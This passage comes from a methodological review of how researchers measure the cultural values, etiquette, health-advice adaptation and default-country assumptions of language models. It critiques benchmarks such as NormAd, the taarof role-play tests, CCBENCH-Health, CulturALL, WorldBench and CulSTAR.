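For comparison, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart on this measure, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. With sampling and reasons, the model was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other. With reasons but no sampling, it was further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

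Sampling probably helps in part because an average of varied replies tends towards the middle of the scale, where most national averages are. Tao and colleagues used settings that nearly always produce the most likely reply, so sampling might have reduced the distances they measured.

A model can match survey answers well on every question and still combine them in unrealistic ways. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, treating each run of the questionnaire as one respondent, and measured how far the model's correlations were from people's. On this measure, the Mistral model with the closest average answers was 1.62 from Americans, while no two of the countries compared were more than 0.95 apart. The model's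 answers were too strongly correlated, as if everyone with one conservative opinion held all the others. Some of that distance may be noise, because correlations from a limited number of model runs are less precise than those from over a thousand survey respondents.

### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey comparisons. Stability means a model's apparent values stay the same when the format changes but the meaning doesn't. Extrapolability means a model that resembles a culture on a few issues will also resemble it on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a particular culture would. The study covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

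To test stability, they took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four-point scales. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, asked for either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of one step on a four-point scale. Changing the format often moved the models' answers by more than that. A tester who used only one format could therefore report a cultural difference that would disappear in another.

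The two results are compatible, even though Durmus and colleagues' main conclusions held when the answer options were shuffled. Random shuffling affects different questions in different ways, so much of its effect can cancel out over thousands of questions, while reversing every scale can push all the answers in the same direction. A model's answers can also move a long way without changing which country's survey answers they most resemble.

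The researchers also had the models assess 600 pairs of cover letters, with the two letters in each pair rewritten to express opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the preferences sharply on some dimensions, especially long-term versus short-term orientation. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach did too. The effect of these roles is weaker evidence of instability, since a job applicant and a hiring manager could reasonably prefer different letters.

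To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This was true of both the human data and the models' answers, so the problem lies in relying on a few dimensions rather than in the models alone. A model or country that resembles Japan on individualism may not resemble it on uncertainty avoidance.

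To test steerability, the researchers told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' averages as those averages were from one another. A prompt tuned on examples of human answers reduced this to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's views than a model is. But here too, they compare a model's individual answers with national averages, which naturally lie close together. A real person's answers would also be some distance from those averages, and the researchers don't report how far, so the improvement from a better prompt is easier to interpret than the claim that the answers are unlike any human's.

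Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, after making it choose between saving people from two countries. In their most useful experiment, Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries using a four-point scale that forced a preference, and again found that GPT-4o favoured some over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

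The preferences may still be meaningful. A model may say that all lives are equal when it has a neutral option, yet favour one side when the scale forces a choice. A report that gives only one of these results can overstate or understate the model's preferences.

### Comparing noise with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. They gave the ten questions of the cultural map to 12 models, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which reply a model samples. For each model and question, they calculated

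noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread across models

Each spread is a standard deviation. Above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

Suppose a model rates the justifiability of abortion from 1 to 10. Its answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 across repeats and 0.8 across prompts, and the average answers of the 12 models have a standard deviation of 1.5. The ratio is

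(0.4 + 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8

so the measurement passes. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that the researchers could calculate, or 42 percent.

Adding the two kinds of noise is strict, because independent sources of variation partly cancel. The usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers the ratio in the example from 0.8 to 0.6. Applied to the figures in the paper's appendix, this method would put roughly a quarter of the 49 pairs below 1.

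A more basic objection is that the "signal" is the spread among the models tested, not among human cultures. In the example, if the 12 models had agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratio would have been 2 and the measurement would have failed, although the model's own answers were just as steady. If all the models gave the same Scandinavian answer, the ratio would be too low to support any conclusion, even though the shared lean would be obvious. Adding one model with unusual answers could make all the others look more reliable.

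The ratio is therefore suited to testing whether two models differ. To tell whether a model is closer to Finland or Jordan, a better denominator would be the spread between countries, as in Khan and colleagues' comparison with 0.114.

The 42 percent also depends on the choice of models. Nine of the 12 were small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they account for 40 of the 49 failures. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the set, failed on only one, but the researchers ran it with settings that removed all variation between repeats, so this result understates its noise. The 42 percent is a good reason to be cautious about the method, but it doesn't show how noisy current leading models are.

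Claude's answers also show why testers need to vary a prompt's wording as well as repeat it. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 other versions of the prompt. When Pourdavood repeated the same prompt to an earlier Claude model, it gave identical answers to most questions. A tester who saw only such repeats would conclude that the values were fixed. A narrow margin of error calculated from repeats alone doesn't account for changes of wording.

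Tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, a shift that Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5 3B moved by only 0.1. These units differ from Tao and colleagues', despite the same rescaling formula, because Nguyen and Ahmad calculated their map from national averages. Averages vary less than individuals do, so an extreme answer moves a model farther on their map. The shift of 2.4 is therefore best compared with other distances on that map.

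The models leaned the same way despite this variation. The researchers could place ten of the 12 models on the map, and under the neutral tone all ten, including four from Chinese developers, fell in its self-expressive half. On average, the other two tones moved them further in that direction. A model's side of the map is therefore much more reliable than its exact coordinates. But all the prompts were in English and used the same ten questions, so the result doesn't show that the lean would persist in Chinese or in a longer conversation.

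The two missing models had refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B would not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, would not answer about national pride. Models tend to refuse sensitive questions, which often distinguish cultures best, so leaving those questions out can distort the comparison. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. The question about God was the fifth noisiest of the ten with the survey's wording, which asks how important God is, but became the noisiest when the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead.

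### The minimum checks

A result is worth reporting as a finding about a model's values if it survives these checks:

- **Rewordings.** Vary the instructions, including their tone and the description of the respondent, but keep the survey's own wording of the question.
- **Reversed options.** Run every scale in both directions, and ask for both numbers and words.
- **Repeats.** Sample replies as a normal user would receive them. Libovický recommends dozens per question. Report their spread as well as the average.
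- **A neutral option.** Run the questions with and without one, and report both results.
- **Refusals.** Give the refusal rate for each question. Don't replace a refusal with the middle of the scale or count it as a stable answer.

Testing every combination of 50 questions, ten wordings, two directions, two scales and 20 repeats would require 40,000 replies from each model. Drawing 100 random combinations for each question reduces that to 5,000 and still covers every kind of variation. The tester can then recalculate the comparison many times from random subsets of the replies, and claim that a model is closer to one country than another only if nearly all of the subsets give that result. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design before the test, so that nobody can choose the format that gives the most interesting answer.

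## Testing conduct: manners, advice and practical tasks

A model that can describe a custom may still break it in conversation. To follow the custom, the model has to notice that it applies, judge whether the user follows it, and act on it instead of reverting to its usual manner. Factual tests and survey questions check none of these steps, so a tester has to put the model in a situation and see what it does.

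### From judging manners to showing them

An earlier approach had models judge other people's behaviour. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn etiquette norms from 75 countries into 2,633 short stories in English. In one story, a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate, and the model must say whether this is acceptable. In Egypt it isn't, because leaving a little food signals that the host provided plenty.

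Some prompts gave only the country, others added a general value such as appreciation of the host's effort, and the most explicit stated the rule. Given the country and the value, the models were right less than 60 percent of the time and people more than 90 percent. Even given the rule, the best model was right less than 82 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent for people. Missing knowledge can't explain those errors, since the prompt supplied the rule. But a model that correctly judges someone else's manners in this test might still respond rudely itself.

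### When the polite answer is to refuse

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness. People decline offers they would like to accept, insist on paying when someone else offers, and play down compliments. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 role-play scenarios to test whether models can take part in it. In one, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up to pour coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first, even if they want some. The test counts "Yes, please, that's very kind" as wrong, though it would be polite in many countries.

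In 30 percent of the scenarios, taarof is inappropriate. In one, an employee offers a chief executive a traditional tea after a meeting, and the executive should accept it because refusing could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behaviour, and its judgments matched human judgments on 94 percent of a sample of 50.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
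| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

A model that has learned nothing about taarof but accepts every offer and thanks people for every compliment will score close to 100 percent in the right-hand column and close to zero in the left. Testers should therefore report the two columns separately. DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy of 56.2 percent, the highest of the five, combines 36.6 percent where taarof was expected with a much higher score where it wasn't.

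The human scores are a useful reference, although each group had only 11 people. Native speakers met the expectation about 82 percent of the time, so a model that scored 100 percent would be following the written rules more strictly than Iranians do.

The scenarios stated that the models were in Iran, and removing this information hardly affected the three larger models. Translating the prompts into Persian had a much greater effect. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent on scenarios where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. These models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof, but they applied it much more when prompted in Persian than when told they were in Iran. For the pumpkin question, by contrast, naming Japan was enough to correct the answer. A tester also has to check scenarios where taarof is out of place before concluding that Persian prompts improve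 judgment, because a model that began to refuse everything would show the same gain.

The results for Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on Persian text, give less support to the idea that fluency brings cultural competence. Dorna scored 40.7 percent where taarof was expected, slightly below the original Llama.

Ordinary measures of politeness don't detect whether a reply follows Persian etiquette. A classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met the Persian expectation. A model can also behave as expected but give the wrong reason. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying, but explained that "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal." The expected behaviour in these scenarios is the same for men and women, yet GPT-4o met it 43.6 percent of the time with women and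 30.9 percent with men. A tester can detect this difference by changing only the user's gender.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also gave 12 worked examples to Llama, which raised its score from 37.2 to 57.6 percent. They conclude that it had some latent knowledge of taarof, though the examples may just have taught it to decline first. Real taarof can go through several rounds of offers and refusals, but every scenario ends after one reply, so a model that would never accept the coffee could still pass.

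### Health advice for people who differ

The taarof scenarios apply the same custom to everyone in Iran. CCBENCH-Health, a health benchmark by Varadarajan and colleagues, instead includes people from the same culture who follow some of its norms and avoid others.

The researchers started with health profiles of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. A language model extracted norms from the profiles and linked each one to the values behind it. They then invented ten patients, or personas, for each culture, and decided at random whether each persona accepts a value (+1) or rejects it (−1). The average determines how the persona treats a norm:

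norm score = sum of the persona's scores on the linked values / number of linked values

The Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions, for example, is linked to respect for authority and to politeness. A persona who accepts both values scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 and follows the norm. One who rejects both scores −1 and avoids it, and one who accepts only one scores 0 and is neutral.

The tested model receives 18 earlier conversations between the persona and an AI assistant, but not these scores. Fifteen of the conversations are on everyday subjects and three are on health. GPT-5.2 generated them, and the researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept hints. One persona mentions eating halal food, and another keeps saying "yes" to show that they are listening, not necessarily that they agree.

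Each persona then asks 52 questions taken from real health forums, which gives 3,120 answers per model across the 60 personas. For every norm the persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 lists what a suitable answer would do, such as moving a dose to after sunset for someone who fasts during Ramadan. It then checks the model's answer against this list.

GPT-5.2 itself, as one of the tested models, accommodated the norms that personas followed 6.5 percent of the time and respected their avoidance of others 51.7 percent of the time. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

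score = 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.115

The harmonic mean suits this purpose because a model can't score well on it with a one-sided strategy. A model that applied every custom to everyone would have a follow rate of 1 and an avoid rate of 0, and one that ignored culture altogether might have the reverse. Both would have a harmonic mean of 0, even though their ordinary average would be 0.5.

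The table shows how two models did with increasing amounts of help.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2, follow | GPT-5.2, avoid | Gemini 2.5 Pro, follow | Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
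| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

Even when the norms were stated outright, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.309 overall and Gemini 0.318. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in applying the norms, and better guesses about the user would not remove it.

### Why a high avoid rate may be a default

GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3 percent when it was given only the question, with no information about the user's preferences, so a rate of about 50 percent doesn't show that a model is adjusting to these users' rejection of certain customs. Standard advice that never mentions fasting, elders or herbal remedies happens to suit a persona who avoids these things. Varadarajan and colleagues call this a Western default.

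They also interpret the difference between the two rates as resistance to adopting non-Western norms, but the question-only baseline makes that less clear. The earlier conversations raised GPT-5.2's follow rate by 3.0 points and its avoid rate by 4.4, so it adapted about equally little to both kinds of preference. Nearly all of the difference between the rates existed before the model read anything about the user. Anyone running such a test should include the question-only condition and report the gain over it.

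### Sensitivity against stereotyping

Efforts to make a model more sensitive to culture can also make it stereotype more. When the prompt stated the norms outright, Gemini's follow rate was 21.8 points higher than with the earlier conversations, but its avoid rate was 5.9 points lower. For DeepSeek-R1, the follow rate rose from 4.4 to 23.7 percent and the avoid rate fell from 46.0 to 27.7 percent. Although the prompt said which norms the persona avoided, the models respected those wishes less often. Perhaps mentioning a custom makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt says the user rejects it.

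Deferring to a male relative is one of the norms in the benchmark, so a developer who optimised only the follow rate could end up with an assistant that tells every Afghan woman to consult her husband. Optimising only the avoid rate would reward an assistant that gives everyone the same standard advice.

How readily a model should act on a cultural norm depends on the norm. An unnecessary remark about halal ingredients adds only a sentence to the answer, while omitting a needed one may lead an observant patient to stop taking a capsule that contains gelatine. With family decisions, the worse mistake is to assume that someone other than the patient decides. Asking "Would you like to involve anyone in your family?" would suit patients who want their family involved and those who don't, so a good test should give credit for such questions.

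Matched pairs make the trade-off easier to measure. The tester describes two users who share a background but differ on one norm, has both ask the same question, and passes the model only if it answers both appropriately. When the users need different advice, a model that gives both the same answer will fail, whether it has stereotyped both or ignored culture for both.

### Is following a norm good advice?

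The design of CCBENCH-Health limits what we can conclude from its low scores. Real people's values tend to be correlated, but the benchmark assigns them at random, so a persona can be strictly religious and reject modesty. The benchmark also treats the absence of a value as opposition to a norm. For example, someone who isn't religious has no reason to avoid halal food and would probably be happy with advice that doesn't mention it.

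The checklists are also demanding. Chinese personas have an average of about eight norms to follow and about eight more to avoid. The researchers selected questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to over 90 percent of the norms, but the norms include not scheduling appointments on the 4th, 14th or 24th of the month. A sensible answer about a skin rash would leave out most of them. Without scores for experienced clinicians, it's hard to know what follow rate a good answer would achieve.

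The grading is also uncertain. On 50 responses, two human annotators agreed with each other 74 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2's judgments matched one annotator's 64 percent of the time and the other's 62 percent. Small score differences between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The most serious objection is to how the study defines a correct answer. The researchers told annotators to treat competence as direct alignment with the persona's preference. But the Chinese norms include stopping prescribed medicine once symptoms subside and waiting to seek care until an illness interferes with daily life. A competent doctor would use this knowledge to explain why the patient should finish the course. A doctor who knows that a patient may say "yes" out of politeness should check that the patient has understood.

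Before scoring, clinicians could mark which norms an answer should respect, such as dietary rules, and which it should anticipate and counter, such as stopping treatment early. The benchmark could then report separate scores for the two groups.

### Practical tasks with a checkable answer

Advice is hard to grade because several answers may be good. *CulturALL* avoids this by setting 2,610 practical problems with short, objective answers. The problems are in 14 languages and cover 51 regions and 16 topics, such as food, travel, work and finance. One problem in Chinese is about which flowers to choose in late August. The model has to work out which festival is approaching, recall its customs and know what different flowers symbolise.

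The problems came from annotators' own experience, existing benchmarks and online posts. The researchers tried each one on three language models. If more than one model solved it, annotators tried to make it harder, for example by replacing a famous place with an obscure one or by combining two problems. They later discarded every problem that all 15 tested combinations of model and settings solved.

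| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.7% | 22.5% |

These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The scores also partly reflect how the problems were selected, since discarding the solved ones lowered every score. Comparisons between settings are more informative. Search raised Gemini's score by 6.6 points, while raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high added only 0.4 points. This suggests that many of the failures came from missing facts, which more reasoning could not supply.

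The sources of the questions are a weakness. The researchers found the online material mainly by searching Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, with Chinese search terms for each country, and had GPT-4o translate the posts. A question about Peru may therefore reflect what Chinese visitors noticed there, the kind of outsider's knowledge that Zhou and colleagues warn about. The annotators for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese speakers who had studied those languages for eight to twenty years. Native speakers should review these question sets before anyone relies on them.

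*CulturALL* also has models answer in as few words as possible, which makes grading easier but leaves the manner of the answer untested. A model could name the right flowers and still write an unsuitable card to send with them.

### Agents that do office work

An agent, a model that uses software to carry out a task, can make cultural mistakes in files and emails as well as in conversation. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and eight settings, with separate American and British versions for English. For example, an agent might have to complete an expense form from receipts scattered across a user's emails. The names, currencies, documents and working habits fit the user's location. To succeed, the agent must pass every check on the result and leave all unrelated files unchanged.

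The best of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 49.2 percent of the tasks. It scored 58.4 percent in American English and 38.6 percent in Chinese. Qwen3 32B had a smaller drop, from 56.0 to 43.5 percent.

Little of this can be attributed to culture. Gemini would have scored 59.3 percent, about ten points higher, if the researchers had ignored changes to unrelated files. They sorted failures into five types, including wrong output, damage to other files and running out of steps, and none of the five is specifically cultural. The tasks also differ between settings, and Ranaldi and colleagues caution against attributing the gaps to language alone. To test cultural competence, a tester could separately check details such as the form of address in an email or the date format in a spreadsheet, and count errors only in tasks that the agent otherwise completed.

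### Keeping to a custom over many turns

Users often reveal what matters to them gradually. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates such users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions, who seek practical help over several turns. The assistant sees only the conversation, while a model grader also sees a list of taboos and criteria for success. GPT-5 mini gave the best help of the 18 models tested.

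One published example shows why the transcripts are worth reading. A Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony in a hotel before a wedding, and the assistant drafts terms for the hotel to sign. The father then points out that the assistant left out fire safety, although he will be bringing incense. The listed criteria for failure included overlooking a conflict between the ritual and the hotel's safety rules, yet the grader gave the assistant five out of five for helpfulness.

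In *CulSTAR*, Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) extended the conversations to up to 20 turns to study "cultural drift", in which a model weakens or contradicts a cultural constraint that still applies. For each turn, a grader decides which constraints apply before it sees the assistant's reply, so that the reply can't influence the decision. It then judges whether the reply respects them.

Three models with about 8 billion parameters respected the constraints in 50 to 67 percent of cases. Only 14 to 31 percent of constraints lasted through five relevant turns without a violation. The second range sounds like steady decline, but a model with no drift at all would also produce a low figure, because each turn is another chance to fail. In English, Qwen3 8B respected constraints 66.6 percent of the time. If its failures were independent, the share of constraints that lasted five turns would be

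0.666⁵ = 0.13

or 13 percent. The actual figure was 30.5 percent, which suggests that the model kept some constraints reliably and broke others repeatedly. It also returned to more than half of the constraints it had broken and was respecting them when they last applied. To demonstrate drift, a tester should compare how often a model respects the same constraints early and late in the conversation.

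Forgetting is only part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a written memory of the user's constraints and briefly trained it to use the memory. In local-language conversations, the share of constraints that lasted five turns rose from 13.6 to 38.4 percent, but direct contradictions went from 10.3 to 12.0 percent of cases. Contradictions became less common only after further training that rewarded the model for checking and revising its replies.

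These tests give the assistant hints about what the user wants. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests whether a model can learn a custom from how people react. The model has a goal, such as getting a favour, and meets a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. The character won't agree unless the model follows a local norm that nobody has explained to it. After each meeting, a grader gives the model a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1, and the model tries again.

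The six models, all small, generally improved when they could keep notes between meetings. In the main experiment, the notes always included some from the same scenario, so the improvement mostly shows that a model can correct a mistake it has already made. But Liu and colleagues also found some transfer to new situations. A model could write the right norm in its notes and still not act on it, so a tester should record both what it writes and what it does at the next meeting.

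## Finding out what a model assumes when no country is named

Users who ask for wedding menu ideas seldom say which country the wedding is in, so the model has to assume one or ask. A tester can find out what it assumes by asking questions that make sense in almost any country and counting the countries, names and objects in the answers.

### How to count, and what to compare the count with

The tester writes open questions that mention no place, such as "What sacred texts are studied?", and asks them in several languages. A person or another model lists the places or objects in each answer. The tester then merges different names for the same thing, such as "Holland" and "the Netherlands", and counts the mentions of each.

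The number of different countries named is a poor summary on its own. Suppose one model mentions Japan eight times, France once and India once, while another mentions them four, three and three times. Both name three countries, but the second spreads its answers much more evenly. Normalised entropy measures this evenness, where p is each country's share of the mentions:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log(number of countries named)

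It is 0.58 for the first model and 0.99 for the second, and 1 would mean a perfectly even spread.

A count also needs a baseline, because an answer can match a country by coincidence. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that replies "21" to a question in Indonesian has not necessarily assumed the user is American. Mor-Lan and colleagues, whose questions about emergency numbers and constitutions opened this subject, therefore subtract the expected overlap:

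US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share expected from overlap

Across 32 models and 11 languages other than English, the average was 24 percentage points (50 − 26). In 17.5 percent of replies, the model gave a correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In only 6.5 percent, it replaced the local answer with the American one. A tester should count these errors separately, because the added answer wastes the reader's time while the replacement misinforms them.

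### Early work on Arabic

An influential early study compared probabilities instead of counting answers. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 628 Arabic prompts from posts on Twitter and 20,368 names of people, dishes, drinks, places and other items, which they labelled Arab or Western. Of the prompts, 378 were neutral and 250 referred to Arab culture. For each prompt, they compared the probability that a model gave to Arab and Western items as the missing word:

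cultural bias score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable / all Arab–Western pairs

On the prompts that referred to Arab culture, most models scored between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as on the neutral prompts. The ideal score was near 0. Even models trained only on Arabic scored high. The researchers describe this as a preference for Western items. Because 50 percent means no preference either way, the scores are better evidence that the models ignored the Arab context.

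The score can also differ from what a user would see. Suppose a model gives kabsa a probability of 4 percent, lasagne 3, steak 2 and mansaf 1. The Western dish is more probable in two of the four pairs, so the score is 50 percent, although the model's most likely answer is an Arab dish.

The 16 models are now old, but the study raised a question that remains open: what should a model assume when an Arabic prompt gives no other context? The researchers point out that Arabic speakers outside the Arab world may prefer a different default from those who live in it. Some of the researchers later extended the approach to Asian languages in *Camellia* (2025).

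### Matching the same thing across languages

A tester who counts the dishes a model names in several languages has to recognise that 寿司 and "sushi" are the same food. *MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Wikidata, a public database that gives each item one identifier and lists its names in many languages. Its software finds cultural items in a model's free text and links them to these identifiers, without translating the answers.

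They then measure how fine-grained, varied and culture-specific the items are, and how far the answers in different languages agree. In an invented example, a model asked about breakfast in Turkey mentions simit, menemen and olives in English, but simit, menemen and sucuk in Turkish. Two of the four different items appear in both answers, so agreement would be 50 percent by one simple measure. "Menemen" is more fine-grained than "eggs" and more specific to Turkey than "olives".

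Zhao and colleagues found that models tended to show stronger cultural awareness in English, which they take as a sign that English prompts elicit more of what a model knows. Gaps in Wikidata could produce a similar pattern, since an item with no Swahili name there is harder to recognise in a Swahili answer. Naous and colleagues found that Wikidata covered places, authors and sports clubs well in Arabic, but had fewer dishes, drinks, clothes and personal names. A tester should therefore check a sample of answers by hand in each language to see how many items the software misses.

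### Why Japan came up so often

The broadest count of countries so far is in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026). With help from GPT-5.1, the researchers wrote 1,320 open questions on 66 topics, from etiquette and crafts to labour and public health, and removed accidental references to places. They asked the questions in 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 prompts per model. The eight models were mostly small or inexpensive versions, such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer ones have since replaced them.

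GPT-4o mini listed up to five countries from each answer. When the researchers checked 264 of its judgments in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, 98.5 percent were correct.

Models mostly mentioned countries where the language of the prompt is official. Each model made between 43 and 78 such mentions per 100 prompts. One answer can name several countries, so these figures are not quite shares of answers. The table shows the averages across the eight models for six of the languages.

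| Prompt language | Countries where the language is official, per 100 prompts | Japan | United States | Different countries named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 | 27 | 19 | 157 |
| Russian | 36 | 13 | 6 | 146 |
| Chinese | 48 | 20 | 14 | 142 |
| Korean | 59 | 10 | 12 | 112 |
| Swahili | 78 | 2 | 4 | 89 |
| Assamese | 83 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 41 |

Among other countries, Japan and the United States came up most. By the study's own counts, Japan came first in five of the eight models and the United States in two, with a tie in the last. The Taiwanese news site TechNews nevertheless reported, in *研究揭密：主流模型為什麼獨鍾日本文化* (2026), that all mainstream models favour Japan, and the study's title suggests the same.

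Even that ranking probably overstates Japan's prominence. The researchers left out mentions of a country when the prompt was in its own language, so the ranking excludes mentions of the United States in English and of Japan in Japanese. English answers, which were the most likely to name other countries, mentioned Japan 2,893 times, while Japanese answers mentioned the United States only 736 times. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan had 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782, and each led in 11 languages. Japan's prominence is far from universal but still remarkable, especially in English, where models mentioned it more often than the United States.

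The result may also show which country a model picks as a good example, rather than where it assumes the user lives. The questions invited the model to pick a place, and the sample answers the researchers gave to some models began "I'll choose". Someone asked to describe a tea ceremony anywhere in the world might well choose Japan without supposing that the questioner is Japanese. But the questions about emergency numbers have a useful answer only for the user's own country, and there the default was American. Questions of that kind are a better test of what a model assumes about users.

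### Before and after instruction training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their post-trained versions to find out when the preferences arise. They also tested OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, including one from just after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. All these tests used the 1,320 questions in English.

| Model | No usable answer | Japan | United States | India | China |
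|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight base models, average | 243 | 148 | 299 | 146 | 70 |
| Same models after post-training | 13 | 341 | 343 | 92 | 97 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 608 | 35 | 186 | 43 | 27 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85 | 395 | 212 | 97 | 26 |
| Final version | 41 | 478 | 171 | 89 | 19 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 109 | 64 | 97 | 84 | 76 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 252 | 130 | 520 | 67 | 29 |
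| Final version | 53 | 163 | 566 | 79 | 34 |

The researchers conclude that post-training concentrates answers on Japan and the United States. Models named an average of 149 countries after post-training, up from 116, but normalised entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65, so the extra countries got few mentions each.

The evidence is stronger for Japan than for the United States. Base models often gave no usable answer, which lowered their counts for every country. As a share of the questions the eight models answered, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26 percent, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26 percent. A model's origin still had an influence after post-training. In the three models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, mentions of China rose from an average of 45 to 214.

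Supervised fine-tuning changed the OLMo models more than any other training stage, but not always in the same direction. It made Japan the favourite in OLMo 3 7B and the United States in OLMo 2 7B. The content of the training examples may therefore matter more than the stage itself, though the researchers did not examine them.

Base models also needed a different prompt, with sample questions and answers. When the researchers gave this prompt to the final OLMo versions, the answers changed somewhat but still favoured Japan and the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave base and instruction-trained models the same style of prompt, and found that instruction training increased the bias towards American answers in questions asked in other languages. The trained models listed more alternatives per question, and the more they listed, the more often the American answer was among them.

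### Does a local answer show competence?

A model that answers an Assamese question with an example from Assam may be using knowledge of the region, or it may have learned only to associate Assamese text with Assam. The study of Japanese culture offers some support for the second explanation. Models mentioned local places most often in languages with little text on the web, and named more countries in languages with a lot of it. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and the number of countries named was 0.84. If local mentions reflected deep knowledge, one might expect them to be most common in the languages with the most text to learn from.

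The pattern can also be sensible. Most people who write in Assamese live in or come from Assam, whereas someone who writes in English could be almost anywhere, so a model that weighed the possibilities correctly would also give more local answers in Assamese. The count measures which country the model associates with a language, not whether the details in its answers are true.

A "local" answer can also assume the wrong country. France accounted for 78 percent of mentions of French-speaking countries in French answers, although most French speakers live elsewhere. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Spanish, where models over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua.

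A tester can check whether a model is using knowledge or a shortcut by adding a clue that conflicts with the most obvious country. For example, a user might write in French about a child's school in Dakar and then ask when the holidays start. A model that answers for France has chosen the country based on the language, despite the clue. If the model answers for Senegal, the tester still has to check that the dates are correct.

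### When the default enters people's own writing

A model's defaults can influence what people write, even when they have their own answer in mind. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers gave an autocomplete tool to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. Whenever these participants paused, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words, which they could accept or ignore.

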